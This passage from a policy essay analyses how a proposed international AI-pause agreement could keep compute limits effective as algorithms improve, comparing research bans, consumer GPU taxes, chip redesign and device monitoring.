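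The technical body could judge when to cut the allowance by testing how capable models from declared training runs have become. However, declared runs above 10^22 FLOP are limited to approved techniques, so the tests would reveal little about a better method kept secret. Scher and colleagues also provide for a review conference every three years, an interval they think may be too long. At the threefold yearly rate they cite, a limit that kept risk constant would fall from 16 H100s to less than one between two conferences.

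Thirty days is also too short for an emergency cut to achieve much. The authors expect governments to register clusters of 16 H100s only in the second year, so a cut from 16 to eight might expire before officials had found many of the newly covered clusters. Either government could then restore the old limit by refusing its consent. A drafter could reverse this default, so the limit fell every year unless both governments agreed to keep it. The 2025 US export rules contained a similar dated schedule, although it raised a limit on transistors.

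Past treaties have set limits below what countries already held. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But governments owned those weapons and knew where they were, whereas no government has a list of gaming cards.

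This difference matters more as the limit falls. A limit of eight H100-equivalents would allow 18 RTX 5090s by TPP. A machine with five of these cards would exceed a limit of two, a PC with three would exceed a limit of one, and a PC with just one would exceed a limit of 0.4. The agreement also forbids governments to leave AI chips in so many places that inspectors cannot monitor them all. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, a government could comply with a limit as low as 0.4 only by taking cards away from their owners.

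Finding the graphics cards would be much harder than paying for them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay the owners. Buying 100,000 RTX 5090s would cost less than $250 million. But if most owners refused to hand over their cards, officials would struggle to pick out the few dangerous owners, because ordinary gamers who did the same would be breaking the law too.

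Plan A sets a production level that triggers action on consumer devices, but it may lack a way to decide what that action should be. A critic of *AI 2040* objected that the deal has no actual decision procedures, despite its detailed rules for making computing visible to governments.

### Restricting research

MIRI's agreement tries to slow the erosion of the limit at its source. It restricts four kinds of research:

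- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- decentralised training that would work outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored by governments) or prohibited. Prohibitions would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

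Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think this ban is necessary because AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let AI keep improving through the other. Without the ban, they expect ordinary computers to become dangerous eventually. They also think algorithms could still improve a lot, since today's AI systems need far more data than a person does to learn the same things.

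Scher and colleagues argue that such a ban could be enforced because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge.

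The estimate is less reassuring about small-scale research. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. They concede that work on alternatives to today's neural networks might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The NanoGPT contest would probably be illegal under the ban, and governments could easily stop it because it is public, but its participants could continue in private on exempt machines.

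AI systems could also do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of its own development could find algorithms that make up for the restrictions on hardware. They did not think the models available at the time were clearly capable of this, but models have improved a great deal since. The agreement lets people keep running old models, so a government that tracked only human researchers could miss research done by AI.

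Objections about scientific freedom are harder to answer. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person works it out independently. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also treated encryption as a military technology until 1996, by which time strong encryption software had spread around the world. This precedent is discouraging because a training method is also information that people can copy.

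Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous recombinant DNA experiments. Scher and colleagues think a ban could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

The restrictions are meant to be as narrow as possible, but a narrow ban could miss important discoveries. The inventors of the transformer first presented it as a network for translating languages, so a narrow ban might have exempted it as a specific application. A ban broad enough to catch the next such invention would also cover much ordinary computer science. The agreement leaves that boundary to the technical body, which can change it for thirty days on the same emergency terms as the cluster limit.

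Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes all AI research public, so that every country can see what the others are doing. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another asked how a deal could survive if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, since each could secretly run it. The first participant agreed that this would be very bad news and thought the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

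A third participant would leave algorithm research legal but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The idea is plausible because researchers need chips to test new methods at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues also argue. But even if methods improved by only 30 percent a year, after 15 years an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could train a model that had originally required about 800.

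### Whether the chip ban would stop faster gaming cards

The agreement's wording would probably let companies keep designing faster gaming cards at first, because the design ban covers AI chips. Scher and colleagues say the technical body might later need to add research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently to the ban, which suggests that the original ban would not cover it.

In practice, the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card shares its chip design with the RTX 5090 gaming card. If the workstation card counted as an AI chip, Nvidia could not design a faster successor to it. It would have to develop its next gaming chip separately and show that none of the work was useful for AI.

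The ban on better manufacturing would affect far more products. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. If chipmakers could not improve those processes, phones, laptops and consoles would improve more slowly too. Gaming cards would not stop improving immediately, though. Nvidia made the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 with essentially the same manufacturing process, and gained most of the extra speed from a larger chip that uses more power. It cannot repeat this indefinitely, because a home PC can supply only so much power and remove only so much heat.

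A freeze on gaming cards would impose a large burden for little benefit if AI methods kept improving quickly, so it becomes worthwhile only once a research ban has slowed that improvement.

### Taxing consumer devices

Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that once consumer production was on course to reach Plan A's trigger, governments could require permits for chips that can train AI and allow unlimited production of redesigned chips that cannot. He expects any tax to be brief because manufacturers would switch to the redesigned chips.

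Under cap-and-trade, governments would decide how much consumer computing power manufacturers could sell each year and issue permits for that amount. A manufacturer that needed more could buy permits from another. If a permit for one H100-equivalent cost $1,000 and permits were allocated by TPP, they would add about $420 to the price of an RTX 5090, $125 to a mid-range RTX 5070 and $25 to an Xbox Series X. The largest increases would be on the fastest cards, which are also the most useful for training.

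The United States used tradable allowances to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The comparison is good in two respects, because only a few companies made those chemicals and substitutes became available. For computing, the substitutes would have to be redesigned chips.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposed such a market for AI for a different purpose: to reward efficiency, because the cost of large-scale computing has pushed out academics and smaller companies and AI's energy use harms the environment. During a pause, that incentive could be harmful, because if developers earned money by finding ways to train with less computing power, they would make a fixed allowance unsafe sooner.

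A tax would do little to stop a small group. About 150 RTX 5090s could reach the threshold for MIRI's training ban in a year. The permits in the example would add about $64,000 to a bill of up to $375,000 for those cards, and a government with a secret project could pay far more. The tax therefore suits Plan A's goal of holding down the world total, but would not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

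MIRI's agreement has no tax or production cap for consumer chips. It allows limits on the yearly production of AI chips and lets member countries sell other chips to each other freely. Sales of other advanced chips to non-members would need authorisation. These include any chips made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which covers those in practically every current gaming PC and phone. People buying these devices in non-member countries would be the first ordinary consumers affected.

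### Redesigning consumer chips

A chip that could run games but not train AI would solve much of the problem without a tax or inspections. It would be hard to design because games use small neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames, and running a neural network involves largely the same matrix multiplications as training one. A manufacturer therefore cannot simply remove the matrix circuits.

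A designer could instead restrict something that training needs more than games do. MIRI's agreement discusses this for monitored data centres, where slow connections between chips would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. Nvidia's gaming cards already lack direct links to each other and slow down when they add up results in 32 bits. But better methods for decentralised or low-precision training would weaken both restrictions, which is another reason a redesign depends on limits to research.

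Manufacturers have a commercial reason to cooperate. IAPS notes that they want companies to buy expensive data-centre chips, and that Nvidia has deliberately limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. It also warns that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards were the only chips they could sell to Chinese AI developers. A pause might create similar pressure everywhere, because strict rules for data-centre chips would make unrestricted gaming cards more valuable.

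Nvidia has tried to limit one use of its gaming cards before. In 2021, people were buying them in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose users earned money by performing huge numbers of calculations. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect mining and run it at about half speed, so that more cards would reach gamers during a shortage. It offered miners a separate range of products. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of three faster cards.

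The limiter lasted about 15 months against miners, who were acting legally and had a strong financial motive. They got around part of it within months, and by May 2022 they could run the cards at close to full speed. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

A limit on AI training would in some ways be harder to build than Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining. Mining was one fixed calculation that a card could be programmed to recognise, whereas training methods vary and keep changing. A treaty would also have to stop people who did not care about profit, while Nvidia only had to make mining unattractive. But a restriction built into the circuits would be harder to remove than one that relied on software and firmware, and a treaty could make tampering illegal.

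Halving the speed of new cards would not be enough. If AI methods improved threefold a year, the gains would cancel a halving in less than eight months and a hundredfold reduction in just over four years. A redesign would also not change existing cards, which would remain a risk until they broke or their owners gave them up.

Plan A would allow unlimited production of redesigned chips, which makes a failure of their restrictions more serious. Manufacturers might sell billions of the chips before anyone found a way to unlock them. The world's unrestricted computing power could then multiply within weeks, and governments could not recall the devices. A cautious version of the plan would keep some limit on production until the chips had withstood years of attempts to break them.

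### Monitoring consumer devices

If none of these measures worked, governments could try to monitor the devices directly. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". Their proposed research restrictions are largely an attempt to avoid the need for it.

Scher and colleagues discuss software updates that would make AI chips report their location, but owners could decline to install them. Governments could bundle the updates with security fixes, which might persuade many ordinary people to accept them, but not someone running a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of roughly two to five years to develop more secure features inside AI chips, and the features would take longer to reach chips in use. Consumer chips would need the same features, and hundreds of millions of older devices would lack them.

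Most verification studies do not address this problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and verification studies and asked at what cluster size each enforcement method stops working. They limited their own analysis to AI accelerators and left consumer GPUs and CPUs to further research. Four of the eight works set thresholds and four set none. The lowest hardware threshold is MIRI's 16 H100s. The 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* would regulate speeds above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s.

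Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive sign outside, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. MIRI's limit is already less than 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably detect.

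They are more optimistic about new chips and chips already under monitoring, because a few factories make all the important parts and inspectors can check each chip separately. Their optimism depends partly on excluding consumer hardware, since general-purpose chips lack built-in security features, and it would not extend to a gaming PC bought years before the agreement.

Measurements of a chip's activity might reveal that a gaming card is being used to train AI. To monitor consumers this way, however, officials would need regular access to data from every card, including cards kept offline, and owners who were hiding training would be the least likely to provide it.

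### How much time each remedy adds

The table compares the remedies by how long they would keep a constant-risk limit above the fastest gaming card. It assumes that the limit starts at 16 H100s and falls on schedule, and that gaming cards otherwise get 11 percent faster each year. In the third column, a research ban slows the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to 1.1-fold.

| Remedy | Without a research ban | With a research ban | Who bears most of the cost |
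|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit on time | 3 years in total | 18 years in total | Owners of small clusters, later gamers |
| Stop gaming cards from getting faster | 3 months more | 20 years more | Chipmakers and buyers of new devices |
| Halve the training speed of gaming cards | 7 months more | 3.5 years more | People who train models at home |
| Cut that speed a hundredfold | 4 years more | 23 years more | People who train models at home |
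| Tax or cap consumer devices | Little, against a small group | Little, against a small group | Everyone who buys a device |
| Monitor consumer devices | Unknown | Unknown | Every owner |

The figures for redesigned cards apply only once the old cards are out of use. They also show only when the limit reaches household machines, not whether officials can find clusters above it.

A research ban that worked this well would add about 15 years by itself, and it would mainly affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people who Scher and colleagues think could contribute to frontier research. Measures on consumer hardware would affect far more people and, without the ban, would achieve much less. The ban and a falling limit would together last about 18 years, and halving the training speed of gaming cards would cover the rest of a 20-year pause. If the ban failed and methods kept improving threefold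 a year, even a hundredfold cut in that speed would bring the total to less than seven years.
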